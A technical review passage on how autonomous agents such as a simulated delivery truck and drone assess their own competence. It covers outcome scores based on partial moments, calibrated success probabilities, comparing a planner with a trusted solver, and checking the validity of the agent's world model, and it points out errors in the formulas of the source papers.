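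Israelsen and colleagues introduce a "meta-utility", a separate function that measures how well the agent's outcomes match the outcomes the evaluator wants. Because the planner never uses it, an evaluator can choose or change it after planning without altering the policy, and without considering whether a planner could optimise it. Israelsen and colleagues set two requirements for the meta-utility. A policy with a higher expected reward than another should ideally also have a higher meta-utility. People should also be able to interpret the result, which matters because they do not judge risks by averages alone.

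### Partial moments

One candidate for the meta-utility is cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people see results as gains or losses relative to a reference point, weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and overweight the probability of extreme results. Such a meta-utility might match a dispatcher's reactions well, but someone would first have to estimate how that dispatcher values each gain or loss and distorts each probability.

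Israelsen and colleagues chose a simpler measure from finance, the ratio of the upper partial moment (UPM) to the lower partial moment (LPM). A partial moment is an average that counts only the outcomes on one side of a threshold:

UPM = E[(z − z\*)^α], counting outcomes above z\*

LPM = E[(z\* − z)^α], counting outcomes below z\*

The exponent α is the order. With order zero, every counted outcome contributes 1, so the ratio is the odds of exceeding the threshold. With order one, the two moments are the average excess and average shortfall from the truck example. Order two squares the distances, so large misses dominate. Israelsen and colleagues use order one because it accounts for the size of a miss and non-specialists can still follow it. Their general formula also allows different thresholds for gains and losses, but in practice they set both to *z\**.

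The ratio can be anything from zero to infinity, so they convert it to a bounded score:

score = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

In one of their test cases, the outcome is equally likely to be −5 or +25 and the threshold is 0. The UPM is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, the LPM is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, the ratio is 5 and the score is 10/15, or two-thirds. With moments of order zero, the ratio would be 1 and the score 0, because success and failure are equally likely. The first score is higher because it takes into account that the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. The score also depends on a setting, *k*, that controls how steeply it rises with the ratio. The formula above uses *k* = 1. With *k* = 2, which squares both moments, the same case would score 0.92.

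The order-one score is the average outcome minus the threshold, divided by the average distance from the threshold. This is because UPM minus LPM equals the first quantity and UPM plus LPM equals the second. Doubling every reward and the threshold leaves the score unchanged, which solves the problem of scale. But the sign of the score depends only on whether the average outcome is above or below the threshold, so an agent that usually fails can have a positive score if its rare successes are large enough.

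The score also does not always meet the first requirement for a meta-utility. The truck that always arrives after nine steps scores 1, while the truck that averages 110 points scores 0.24. Without discounting, a planner that maximises expected reward would choose the second truck's policy. A dispatcher would probably prefer the first truck, so the requirement may be too strict. If an evaluator wants something different from what the agent maximises, their rankings will sometimes differ.

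### Different risks with the same score

Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that very different risks can produce the same score. A moderately positive score might come from frequent small gains with a remote chance of a large loss, or from frequent small losses with a remote chance of a large gain. Each of the invented agents below scores two-thirds against a threshold of 0.

| Possible outcomes | Chance of exceeding 0 | Score at z\* = 0 | Score at z\* = 10 |
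|---|---|---|---|
| −5 or +25, equally likely | 50% | 0.67 | 0 |
| −500 or +2500, equally likely | 50% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| +10 in 99% of runs, −198 in 1% | 99% | 0.67 | −1 |
| −5 in 90% of runs, +225 in 10% | 10% | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The chance of exceeding the threshold ranges from 10 to 99 per cent. A supervisor who saw only the score could not tell the third agent, which nearly always does slightly better than required, from the fourth, which nearly always fails. The supervisor also could not check the bakery's requirement that 95 per cent of runs succeed, because no score corresponds to a 95 per cent success rate in every case.

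One remedy is to compute the score at several thresholds, which Israelsen and colleagues call a confidence profile. The last column of the table shows that a second threshold is enough to separate these four agents. A profile needs no new rollouts because the same histogram can be used for every threshold. It also makes it harder for a developer to pick only the threshold most favorable to the agent. Other options are to use a higher order or separate thresholds for gains and losses.

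The choice of outcome can also hide weaknesses. Because the truck loses 100 points for each step on the road, its best policy accepts some risk of capture to arrive sooner. Israelsen and colleagues concede that a score based on total reward therefore mainly reflects the truck's ability to reach the goal quickly, and much less its ability to avoid the gang. An evaluator who cares about both can compute a score for each, but two good scores don't establish that the truck will do both in the same run.

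### What "Omega ratio" means

A reader who follows these measures back to finance will run into a difference in terminology. Israelsen and colleagues call the order-zero ratio, the odds of exceeding the threshold, the Omega ratio. In finance, the name usually refers to the order-one ratio. Benhamou, Guez and Paris (2019), in *Omega and Sharpe ratio*, take their definition from Keating and Shadwick, who introduced the measure in 2002:

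Ω(θ) = ∫ from θ to ∞ of [1 − F(r)] dr ÷ ∫ from −∞ to θ of F(r) dr

Here *r* is the return on an investment, θ is the threshold, and *F(r)* is the probability of a return no higher than *r*. The top integral equals the average excess over the threshold and the bottom one the average shortfall, so this is UPM/LPM with α = 1. *Downside Risk analysis applied to Hedge Funds universe* also expresses Omega as a ratio of average gains to average losses. For the case with outcomes of −5 and +25, Omega is therefore 5 in the financial sense and 1 in Israelsen and colleagues' sense. The difference doesn't affect their calculations, but anyone comparing published "Omega" values needs to check the order.

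The financial literature also has some warnings about the order-one ratio, Omega. Benhamou and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal distribution, Omega rises and falls with the Sharpe ratio (the average margin over the threshold divided by the standard deviation), so calculating Omega as well gives no new ranking. The truck's two-humped results fall outside this family, so the full histogram is worth having. Benhamou and colleagues also cite a finding by Bernard and others that investors who maximise Omega can take excessive risks. FaMSeC only reports its score, but a developer who tuned an agent to raise that score might meet the same problem.

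### Ordered classes of outcome

The third agent in the table above reaches exactly +10 in 99 per cent of runs, yet at a threshold of 10 it scores −1, the worst possible score, because a run that lands exactly on the threshold has an excess of zero and adds nothing to the UPM. This matters a great deal for counts but hardly matters for a continuous quantity such as time, where exact ties are rare.

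Generalized Outcome Assessment (GOA) corrects this and lets evaluators use outcomes other than reward. The evaluator numbers the ordered classes of outcome from worst to best. Each class gets a whole number *z*, and *z\** is the lowest acceptable class. With *P(z)* for the share of rollouts in each class, the two moments become:

UPM = Σ (z − z\* + 1) P(z), over classes at or above z\*

LPM = Σ (z\* − z) P(z), over classes below z\*

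The conversion to a score is the same as before. Because of the +1, a run that just meets the requirement counts as one step of success, and a run that misses by one class counts as one step of failure.

Suppose a search drone finds 0, 1, 2 or 3 targets with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. If the supervisor requires at least two, the UPM is 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.0. The LPM is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the score is 0.6/1.4, about 0.43. The other requirements work the same way:

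| Targets required | Probability of success | UPM | LPM | GOA score | Score without the +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| At least 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| All 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.57 | −1.00 |

Without the +1, a drone that found all three targets in 99 runs out of 100 would still score −1 against a requirement to find all three. In the table, a drone that succeeds in 70 per cent of runs scores 0.43, so a supervisor would be wrong to read the score as a probability.

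The score depends on how the evaluator divides up the outcomes. With only two classes, success and failure, the score would be twice the probability of success minus one, and the same drone would score 0.80, 0.40 and −0.40 for the three requirements. An evaluator who numbers the classes can also judge how much worse one outcome is than another without noticing, although ordered classes seemed to avoid that judgement. If the dispatcher numbers the four delivery classes from 1 for robbed to 4 for on time and requires a 4, a late run misses by one step and a robbery by three, so one robbery counts the same as three late deliveries. This ratio comes from numbering the classes at equal intervals, and a dispatcher who considers robbery thirty times worse than lateness would need different numbers.

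### Forecasting with a learned model

All these scores need rollouts, which require a model of what happens after each action. The truck's designers could write one down because the truck and the gang move between a limited number of junctions. Such a model is hard to write for a light aircraft in wind, because its position, speed and attitude vary continuously.

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, trained a neural network on recorded runs to model the system. The training runs used random actions, so the network learned how the system responds in general rather than how to do one task. It then forecast whole runs from only the starting state and a way of choosing actions, with each forecast slightly different. In one simulated task, a jointed arm had to push a ball to a target. From 100 forecasts, the researchers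 could answer a user's question with "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds", or estimate a 4 per cent chance that the ball would exceed 0.8 metres per second.

These percentages are the shares of forecasts in which the event occurred. The network's probabilities matched the frequencies in the actual simulation more closely than those of two common alternatives, though not perfectly. One alternative always predicted the same result from the same start, so it could only forecast success or failure with certainty. Acharya and colleagues note that their network captured the randomness in its training data but did not measure the uncertainty caused by gaps in that data. In conditions unlike those in the data, it could assign high probabilities to wrong outcomes.

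### An uncrewed aircraft in two winds

Conlon and colleagues combined a learned model with GOA in their 2025 study. They simulated a fixed-wing aircraft with a 2.6-metre wingspan and a mass of 2.6 kg. It had 60 seconds to visit as many of six targets as it could, and a pass within 25 metres counted as a visit. They trained a neural network on 40,000 one-minute flights with random control movements. During a mission, the aircraft used the network to predict the results of many action sequences, carried out the first action of the best sequence, and planned again a second later.

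The experiment covered two conditions, calm air and a constant wind of 7.07 metres per second, with 25 rollouts in each. The paper's diagram shows the learned network generating these rollouts, but according to its description of the experiment, they came from Gazebo, the flight simulator that had supplied the training data. If so, the network affected the results through the aircraft's planning, and the study did not test whether forecasts from the network alone would have been accurate.

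| Outcome | Calm: mean (standard deviation) | Wind: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

Conlon and colleagues computed a profile for each outcome by varying the requirement. In calm air, the aircraft almost always visited three targets, so its score was 1 for any requirement up to three and −1 for four or more. In wind, it visited between zero and four targets, so its score fell more gradually as the requirement rose. The score was close to zero for a requirement of three. For four, it was slightly higher than in calm air because a few flights reached a fourth target, but it was still in the category the researchers label "very bad".

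The times to the first target show why the spread matters. The wind carried the aircraft to its first target sooner in some runs, and the average was a second shorter than in calm air, but in other runs the aircraft arrived only near the end of the mission. The two profiles were still similar. Both scored −1 for requirements under 10 seconds and 1 for those over 20, and calm air scored slightly higher in between. A supervisor who asked only about 20 seconds would get "very good" for both conditions and would not learn that the arrival time was much less predictable in wind.

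A supervisor might ask whether the aircraft will finish with at least 40 per cent of its battery charge. The answer was "very good" confidence in calm air and "very bad" in wind. Those labels are stronger than the odds seem to justify. If the battery levels were roughly normally distributed, the means and standard deviations in the table would imply about a 70 per cent chance of success in calm air and 29 per cent in wind. The GOA formula would turn these into scores of about 0.59 and −0.59, which fall within the ranges for "very good" and "very bad". But the researchers describe "very good" as a high certainty of success, and few people would describe a 70 per cent chance that way.

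The number of rollouts also limits how certain the results are. Even if all 25 calm flights visited three targets, the true failure rate in the simulator could be as high as 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The score does not reflect this uncertainty, because it would be exactly 1 after either 25 or 25,000 successful flights.

Sampling the flights took 46.7 seconds on average on a laptop, while the analysis took 0.0005 seconds. Once the flights have been sampled, a supervisor can therefore check as many thresholds as they like almost instantly, but a different wind requires sampling again. That delay is acceptable before take-off, but it would use up most of a 60-second mission if the aircraft had to reassess itself in flight.

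Conlon and colleagues call it obvious that the aircraft did better in calm air. They did not compare the scores with the results of a separate set of flights, so it is unknown how accurately the scores would predict the outcome of a new mission.

### A calibrated probability

An alternative to the score is to give the supervisor a probability corrected against past results. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) develops a way to do this. The user sets a target range for some total, such as the reward at the end of a run. At each time step, the agent estimates the probability that the final total will fall inside the range, and alerts the user if this probability drops below an agreed level, such as 0.99. Guyer and Dietterich call this arrangement an "autonomy contract".

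Their method needs a large collection of completed runs under one fixed policy, divided into two parts. A statistical model learns from the first part to predict the whole distribution of final totals from the current state. Such models are often overconfident or underconfident, so the method uses the second part to correct the model. For each run in the second part, it records where the actual total fell in the predicted distribution. If the model were right, a tenth of the totals would fall in each tenth of their predicted distributions.

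Suppose the model gives tonight's delivery a 5 per cent chance of ending below zero. But in 120 of 999 calibration runs, the result fell within what the model had considered the lowest 5 per cent. The method then raises the estimate to about 12 per cent. To get the probability of a range, it corrects the probabilities of falling below the upper and lower limits in this way and subtracts one from the other. In symbols, the corrected probability of a result below *y* is:

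F_cal(y) = (number of calibration runs with αᵢ < F(y)) / (n + 1) + 1 / (2n + 2)

Here *F(y)* is the probability the model assigns to a result below *y*, αᵢ is where the result of calibration run *i* falls in the distribution predicted for that run, and *n* is the number of calibration runs.

The approach belongs to conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out cases to correct a model's uncertainty without assuming any particular shape for the distribution. An earlier conformal method, by Romano and colleagues, works in the other direction, so the user names a probability and gets a range. Guyer and Dietterich showed that this method cannot simply be reversed, because its corrected 80 per cent and 90 per cent ranges can be identical, in which case the range does not determine the probability. They avoided the problem by correcting the probabilities instead of the ends of the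 range.

They proved that, with n calibration runs, the probability that a new run's result falls in the lowest β of its corrected distribution is within 1/(2n + 2) of β, for any level β. With 2,500 calibration runs, the difference is at most about 0.0002. The main assumption is that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all of them come independently from the same mix of conditions. The model must also not have been trained on the calibration runs, and no two results can have the same position in their predicted distributions.

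This guarantee is strong, but it holds only on average over all the runs and calibration sets that might have come up. Guyer and Dietterich state that it does not hold for a particular starting state or for the limits a user chooses. The corrected probabilities could be too high on every wet night and too low on every dry one and still satisfy it. Even a model that ignored the current state and always predicted the long-run distribution would satisfy it. The guarantee also applies to each time step separately, so it does not limit how often an agent that checks at every step raises a false alarm.

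Evidence about users' actual targets has to come from experiments. Guyer and Dietterich simulated 10,000 episodes of small battles in the video game StarCraft 2 and 10,000 episodes of controlling invasive tamarisk trees along a river network. For each, they used 2,500 episodes to train the model, 2,500 to calibrate it and 5,000 to test it, and repeated this with five random divisions of the data. The target range covered the middle 80 per cent of final rewards. The average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.013 for StarCraft 2 and 0.004 for tamarisk.

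Those gaps are very small, but answering "80 per cent" every time would have done about as well on that measure, since 80 per cent of all runs ended in the range. The method's estimates were more useful than a constant answer because many moved close to 0 or 1 as an episode went on and its result became clearer. Guyer and Dietterich left testing the model without its correction to future work, so the experiments don't show how much the correction contributed.

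The best approach for a supervisor depends partly on the available data. The bakery could calibrate the truck's probabilities after a few thousand runs on its usual roads, but a storm or a new road network would break the assumption of exchangeability. The bakery could simulate runs in those conditions, but then the guarantee would apply only to the simulator. A FaMSeC score comes with no guarantee, but it needs no record of past runs, and the agent can compute one for roads it has never driven if its model is good enough.

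A probability can be checked directly against a required success rate, while an order-one score also reflects how bad the failures are. For the truck at the start of this section, the score of 0.24 combines three facts that the dispatcher would understand better separately: 70 per cent of runs arrive on time, 20 per cent arrive late and 10 per cent end in robbery. From these percentages alone, the dispatcher can see that the truck fails both parts of a standard requiring at least 95 per cent of runs to arrive on time and no more than 1 per cent to end in robbery.

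## Judging the planner against a trusted one

A low outcome score can mean that the task is hard or that the agent planned badly. The truck's unfinished policy scored −1 because of bad planning. Israelsen and colleagues ran it on the easiest of their three road networks, where a converged policy (one that more computing would no longer improve) scored well. On the hardest network, even the best possible policy led to capture.

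FaMSeC's solver quality indicator compares the agent's solver with a reference solver on the same task to distinguish a poor solver from a hopeless task. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) compares solver quality to an athlete's ability. An able athlete may know that a game is lost, while a weak one may misjudge the chances of winning. Similarly, a good solver may face roads where it has no chance of success, and a bad solver's forecast is a poor guide to what is achievable on the roads.

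The indicator measures only how well the solver turns the agent's model of the task into a policy. It does not test whether the model's roads, gang and rewards are accurate.

### What to compare

Israelsen and colleagues wanted a measure that reflects how well a solver does on the task at hand, works for different kinds of solver, and extends to tasks the agent has never encountered. Some obvious measures can't compare different kinds of solver, because the solvers can produce very different policies.

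Value iteration evaluates every state, while Monte Carlo tree search evaluates only those that its simulations reach. Tree search starts from the truck's current state, tries an action, and simulates what might follow for a fixed number of steps, called the search depth. It uses the simulated rewards to update its estimate of how good that action is. After many repetitions, it picks the action with the best estimate.

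An evaluator could compare the values that two solvers give to each state. In theory, these values should not depend on the solver, so a disagreement would reveal an error. But this works only if both solvers cover the same states and describe them in the same way. The evaluator could also compare coverage, the share of all states and actions that a policy handles, but coverage is a poor guide to quality. A well-tuned tree search that covers little may choose better actions than value iteration that covers everything but stops too early.

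Israelsen and colleagues therefore compare the distributions of total reward that the policies produce. Software can simulate a policy from any solver and add up the rewards. The main drawback is that the simulations take time, though usually less than finding the policy. An evaluator could use another outcome, such as arrival time, but total reward is convenient because it is close to what solvers try to maximise.

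Comparing rewards leaves out some things an evaluator may want to know about a solver. A solver that takes an hour to find a route gets the same score as one that takes a second, as long as their routes are equally good.

### A slower solver as the reference

The best possible policy for each task would be the ideal reference, but an agent that could compute it would simply use it. Israelsen and colleagues therefore compare the planner with a "trusted solver", which has more time, memory or processing power than the agent will have in use. For the truck, this might be a tree search that looks further ahead and runs more simulations. They argue that people can often judge their own limits without knowing the best way to do a task, provided they have a high enough standard to compare themselves with.

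The trusted solver is too slow for the truck to run before every delivery, so the truck has to predict how well the solver would have done. Israelsen and colleagues based this approach on empirical hardness models, which Kevin Leyton-Brown, Frank Hutter and others developed to predict how long an algorithm will take on a particular problem. They trained these models on measurable features of problems the algorithm had already solved. Their work dealt with NP-complete problems, a class of hard problems in which two cases of the same size can take very different amounts of time to solve.

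In FaMSeC, the prediction concerns rewards instead of running time. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a trusted solver that can handle any task of the kind the agent may meet.
2. Generate a set of training tasks, such as random road networks with different starting positions.
3. Solve each training task with the trusted solver, simulate its policy many times and record the total rewards.
4. Train a surrogate model to predict the mean and spread of those rewards from features of the task, such as the number of junctions.
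5. On a new task, run the agent's own solver, called the candidate, and simulate its policy.
6. Compare the candidate's rewards with the surrogate's prediction for the trusted solver.

Engineers can do the first four steps in advance on powerful computers, leaving only the last two for just before a delivery. The rollouts from step 5 can also supply the outcome score.

### From two distributions to one score

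Step 6 turns the comparison into a number between 0 and 2, using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the candidate (μ_c, σ_c) and the trusted solver (μ_t, σ_t).

The calculation starts with the Hellinger distance, *H*, which measures how little two probability distributions overlap. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. For two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, its square is:

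H² = 1 − √[2σ_cσ_t / (σ_c² + σ_t²)] × exp[−(μ_c − μ_t)² / (4(σ_c² + σ_t²))]

This distance does not show which solver is better. It also ignores scale. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of two solvers with mean rewards of 1 and 2 and almost no variation. Their distributions barely overlap, so the distance is almost 1, but a difference of one point is trivial if rewards on other tasks run from −1000 to 1000. The calculation therefore includes a scale factor:

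f = |μ_c − μ_t| / (r_H − r_L)

Here r_H and r_L are the highest and lowest rewards in the surrogate's training data. The scale factor, the distance and a sign combine into a margin, *M*, which a further formula turns into the score:

M = sgn(μ_c − μ_t) × f^κ × H

score = 2 / (1 + exp(−5M))

The sign function, sgn, is +1 if the candidate has the higher mean and −1 if it has the lower one. The exponent κ, which Israelsen and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how much the scale factor matters. A score of 1 means the solvers are equally good by this measure, a score near 0 means the candidate is much worse, and a score near 2 means it is much better.

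Suppose the surrogate predicts that the trusted solver would average 1000 points on tonight's network, and the truck's own solver averages 800. Both have a standard deviation of 400, and rewards in the training data span 4000 points. The squared distance is 1 − exp(−0.03125), about 0.031, so *H* is about 0.175. The scale factor is 200/4000, or 0.05, and its square root is about 0.224. Multiplying *H* by this square root and adding the sign gives a margin of about −0.039. The score is 2 / (1 + exp(0.196)), about 0.90.

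These formulas correct two slips in the journal version of Israelsen and colleagues' paper. That version defines the sign using the trusted mean minus the candidate mean, which would put a worse solver above 1. Their 2018 paper has the means in the right order, and both papers include a table in which a candidate with a lower mean scores 0.667.

The other slip is in both papers, which print exp(−M/5) where the formula above has exp(−5M). Both state that the score levels off when *M* is near 1 or −1, but at a margin of 1 the printed formula gives only 1.10, while the corrected one gives 1.99. The table also supports the correction, because under the printed formula a score of 0.667 would require a gap between the means at least twelve times as large as the whole range of rewards. Anyone who implemented the printed formula would get a score of 0.996 in the worked example, which would give the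 dispatcher no hint that the truck's solver earns a fifth less than the trusted one.

The exponent is less well justified than the rest of the formula. The 2018 paper says the Hellinger distance should matter more when the scale factor is small, but the journal version says it should matter more when the scale factor is large. Israelsen and colleagues chose 0.5 in both papers because the results looked reasonable, and in 2018 they suggested that user studies could look for a better value.

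### How the score behaves

The invented candidates below all face a trusted solver with a mean of 1000 and a standard deviation of 400.

| Candidate's mean | Candidate's standard deviation | Range of training rewards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 400 | 4,000 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 400 | 4,000 | 0.27 |
| 1200 | 400 | 4,000 | 1.10 |
| 1200 | 1200 | 4,000 | 1.26 |
| 1000 | 1200 | 4,000 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 400 | 2,000 | 0.86 |
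| 800 | 400 | 40,000 | 0.97 |

The score is not a ratio of the candidate's competence to the trusted solver's. The candidate that scores 0.90 earns 80 per cent of the trusted solver's average reward, and no candidate can score more than 2, however much better it is. Israelsen and colleagues loosely describe the score as a "competence gain", in which 1 means one times the trusted solver's competence.

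The range of training rewards has a large effect on the score. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' examples, the same pair of distributions scores 0.667 with a range of 5 and 0.002 with a range of 0.05. The score needs some measure of scale, but the range depends on just the highest and lowest rewards in the training data. A few disastrous training runs would widen it and move every candidate's score closer to 1, even though no solver had improved.

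The score also treats risk oddly. When a candidate has a lower mean than the trusted solver, a large enough difference in spread lowers its score further, a penalty that Israelsen and colleagues point to in one of their experiments. When the candidate has a higher mean, the same difference raises its score. In the table, tripling the standard deviation of a candidate that averages 1200 raises its score from 1.10 to 1.26, although most dispatchers would prefer the steadier solver. If the means are equal, the scale factor is zero, so the spread has no effect.

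### Search depth on two road networks

Israelsen and colleagues tested the indicator by changing the search depth of the truck's solver on two networks, one with 13 junctions and one with 45. Each move took the truck to its chosen junction with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise to a different neighbouring one. The truck gained 2000 points for arriving, lost 2000 for being caught, and lost 200 for each step that led to neither. They ran the trusted solver directly in these tests, so the results do not depend on a surrogate.

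| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions | 13 | 45 |
| Trusted solver's search depth | 9 | 25 |
| Candidates' search depths | 1 to 10 | 1, 4, 7 and so on to 28 |
| Simulations per decision | 100 | 1,000 |
| About as good as the trusted solver | Depths 6 to 10 | Depths 22 to 28 |

On the small network, solvers with depths of 1 to 3 were much worse than the trusted one, but a depth of 6 was enough, and looking further ahead gained almost nothing. An engineer could therefore save computing time by limiting the depth to 6.

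On the large network, solvers with depths of 7 and 10 did very badly compared with the trusted solver, even though they ran ten times as many simulations per decision as the solvers on the small network. Israelsen and colleagues conclude that the depth-9 solver's ability on the small network does not extend to the large one. They did not run depth 9 on the large network, but the results for 7 and 10 make the conclusion fairly safe. This is the most useful finding in the experiments for a supervisor. The same software, with settings that an engineer had shown to be adequate, can become a poor planner when the map gets bigger, and a supervisor could not foresee this from a record of good deliveries on small networks.

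On the large network, the solver with a depth of 1, which looks only one step ahead, surprisingly scored 0.83, well above solvers that look 7 or 10 steps ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that this solver has too little foresight to hesitate, whereas solvers with depths of 4 to 19 look far enough ahead to detect the gang, so their trucks hesitate and lose points at every step. This is plausible, particularly if the customer is too far away for those solvers to detect the reward for arriving. But it is a guess, and they do not report how often each solver's truck hesitated or was caught.

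The rewards may explain part of the result. A truck that the gang catches after three steps ends with −2600 points, which is better than the −3000 for a truck that dodges the gang for 25 steps and then arrives safely. A score of 0.83 therefore does not mean that the truck usually arrived, and a bakery that cares mainly about getting its doughnuts delivered might prefer one of the hesitant solvers. An evaluator could check this by comparing the solvers on successful deliveries as well as on reward.

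For both networks, the trusted solver and every candidate used tree search. One of the main reasons for using reward distributions was to compare different kinds of solver, but in 2018 Israelsen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet tried this directly. The experiments in the journal version don't do so either. The formula allows such a comparison because it uses only rewards.

### Predicting the trusted solver's rewards

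The other experiments used the surrogate. Israelsen and colleagues generated 500 random road networks with 8 to 35 junctions and kept 341. They dropped networks that were too dense for people to read easily, because they also wanted the data for a study with human participants. They also dropped networks in which the truck started too close to its destination or to the gang. They then trained two small neural networks, one to predict the mean of the trusted solver's rewards and the other to predict the spread.

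An experiment on the 13-junction network compared solvers of depth 1 and 3 with a trusted solver of depth 8, and varied the probability that the truck goes where the solver sends it.

| Chance of moving as intended | Candidate with depth 3 | Candidate with depth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Slightly better than trusted | Moderately worse |
| 0.75 | Slightly worse than trusted | Much worse |

The pattern makes sense because a careful plan soon becomes useless if the truck goes the intended way only a quarter of the time. A solver gains more from looking far ahead when the truck usually goes the intended way.

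In a further experiment, Israelsen and colleagues also varied the exploration constant, which controls how readily tree search tries actions that have not looked promising so far. They compared each solver with the trusted one at two combinations of settings. The depth-3 solver was slightly worse at both, while the depth-1 solver was slightly better at one and moderately worse at the other.

The surrogate's predictions showed that the trusted solver did best when the truck nearly always moved as intended, and that its rewards varied widely when the probability of this fell below 0.9. Below about 0.65, changing the exploration constant would probably make little difference. An engineer who expects such conditions could learn from these predictions alone, before building anything, that it may be better to adjust a different setting or choose another kind of solver.

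The paper is inconsistent about how Israelsen and colleagues trained the surrogate. The trusted solver has a depth of 8 in the experiments but 3 in an appendix, which says they chose 3 because it worked best on varied tasks with modest computers. The surrogate in the appendix also has only two inputs, the number of junctions and the probability of moving as intended, so it could not have predicted the effect of the exploration constant. At least one experiment therefore seems to have used a different surrogate. The qualitative results are still believable, but nobody could reproduce the exact scores from the paper alone.

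### When a hard road looks like a bad planner

A more serious problem is that a network's difficulty also depends on where the truck, the gang and the customer start, and on how many routes connect them. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that such features are probably relevant, but they left them out of the inputs. Two networks with 13 junctions therefore get the same prediction even if one has an open road to the customer and the other has the gang on the only route.

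Suppose the surrogate predicts a mean of 1000 for both, with a standard deviation of 400 and a reward range of 4000. On the blocked network, the trusted solver would actually average −500. A candidate that plans equally well would also average −500, but its solver quality score would be about 0.12. The dispatcher would wrongly conclude that the planner is bad and ask for more computing time, which would not help.

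There are signs that this happened in Israelsen and colleagues' own data. They calculated the outcome score and solver quality for the 341 networks and simulated one delivery on each. Deliveries succeeded more often where both scores were high. They made this comparison only after settling the formulas, so they could not have adjusted the formulas to fit it. But by their description, the trusted solver itself planned these deliveries, so an accurate surrogate should have produced solver quality scores close to 1 on every network, yet some were low. If the description is right, solver quality was partly measuring the difficulty of the roads, which would also help explain why deliveries succeeded more often where it was high.

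Israelsen and colleagues argue that the surrogate's errors matter less than they might seem to, because the candidate's rewards often differ greatly from the trusted solver's. This is a fair defence when the candidate is much worse, but an error of a few hundred points could hide or reverse a smaller difference, such as that between 800 and 1000 points.

More inputs would help, as would a surrogate that reports its own uncertainty. Israelsen and colleagues recommended reporting uncertainty in 2018 so that users could see where to trust the prediction, and the journal version names Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes as suitable models. An ordinary neural network gives a definite answer for any input, even a road network of 45 junctions when it was trained on none larger than 35. The training data also had no examples of a truck that starts right beside the gang, because Israelsen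 and colleagues removed those road networks, though a dispatcher would particularly want a reliable score then. Engineers could also run the trusted solver overnight on a sample of the day's real road networks and compare the results with the surrogate's predictions.

### A poor reference and a misleading average

Even with a perfect surrogate, a score of 1 shows only that the candidate matches the trusted solver. In 2018, Israelsen and colleagues wrote that this solver "may be optimal, or it may be abysmal", and that across all possible tasks it will probably do very badly on some. If an engineer had chosen the depth-10 solver as the reference for the large network, it would have scored exactly 1 against itself, and the depth-1 solver would probably have scored more than 1.

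A score clearly above 1 means that the trusted solver is not optimal or that one of the reward estimates is wrong, because no solver can have a higher expected reward than the best possible policy. If the trusted solver is as bad as the candidate, the score gives no such warning. For small networks, an engineer can compare the trusted solver with value iteration. For large ones, the engineer can increase its search depth and number of simulations until its rewards stop improving, though a different kind of solver might still do better.

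The last weakness comes from reducing each distribution to a mean and a standard deviation. Israelsen and colleagues admit that a Gaussian can be a poor description of the truck's two-peaked rewards. They report that it often captures enough to be useful. The following pair of planners, under the original rewards of +1000, −1000 and −100, shows how badly it can go wrong:

- A bold planner arrives after four steps in half of its runs, for 600 points each, and is caught after four steps in the other half, for −1400 each.
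- A patient planner arrives after nine steps in 80 per cent of its runs, for 100 points each, and is caught after fourteen steps in the rest, for −2400 each.

The patient planner and the bold planner both average −400 points with a standard deviation of 1000, so each scores exactly 1 against the other. But the patient planner loses the doughnuts in 20 per cent of runs, and the bold one loses them in 50 per cent.

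Israelsen and colleagues also give a version of the Hellinger distance for histograms, which can describe distributions of any shape. For these two planners the distance would be 1, the maximum, because they never earn the same reward. But the score would still be 1, because equal means make the scale factor zero. To catch this difference, an evaluator has to compare the planners' success rates directly, which needs no new rollouts if the trusted solver has already run on the same task. If the surrogate predicts only a mean and a spread, engineers would have to train it to predict the trusted solver's success rate as well before using it for this comparison.

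## Checking the agent's model of the world and of its goal

The outcome score and the solver quality score both come from simulations inside the agent's own model. If that model is wrong, the scores can be wrong too, however good the planner is. Suppose that in the truck's model, the gang has a 10 per cent chance of catching the truck after three steps, and otherwise the truck arrives after six. Under the original rewards and a threshold of zero, the outcome score is 0.47. If the gang has bought faster motorcycles and the real chance of capture is 40 per cent, the score should be −0.37.

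A better planner would not fix this, because it would only find a better route to escape the old motorcycles in its model. Solver quality would stay near 1, since the trusted solver plans against the same old motorcycles. Extra rollouts would only estimate the wrong probability more precisely. Israelsen and colleagues therefore make trust in both scores depend on the model's validity.

### Fit to recorded runs

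Model validity is the FaMSeC indicator for how well the model's predicted transitions match the actual ones. Israelsen and colleagues treat it as a goodness-of-fit problem, asking how plausible it is that the model produced the states, actions and rewards logged in past runs. If the logs record these in the same terms as the model, only the transition probabilities remain to be tested. The runs don't have to be well planned, since even a badly planned one shows where the truck went after each turn.

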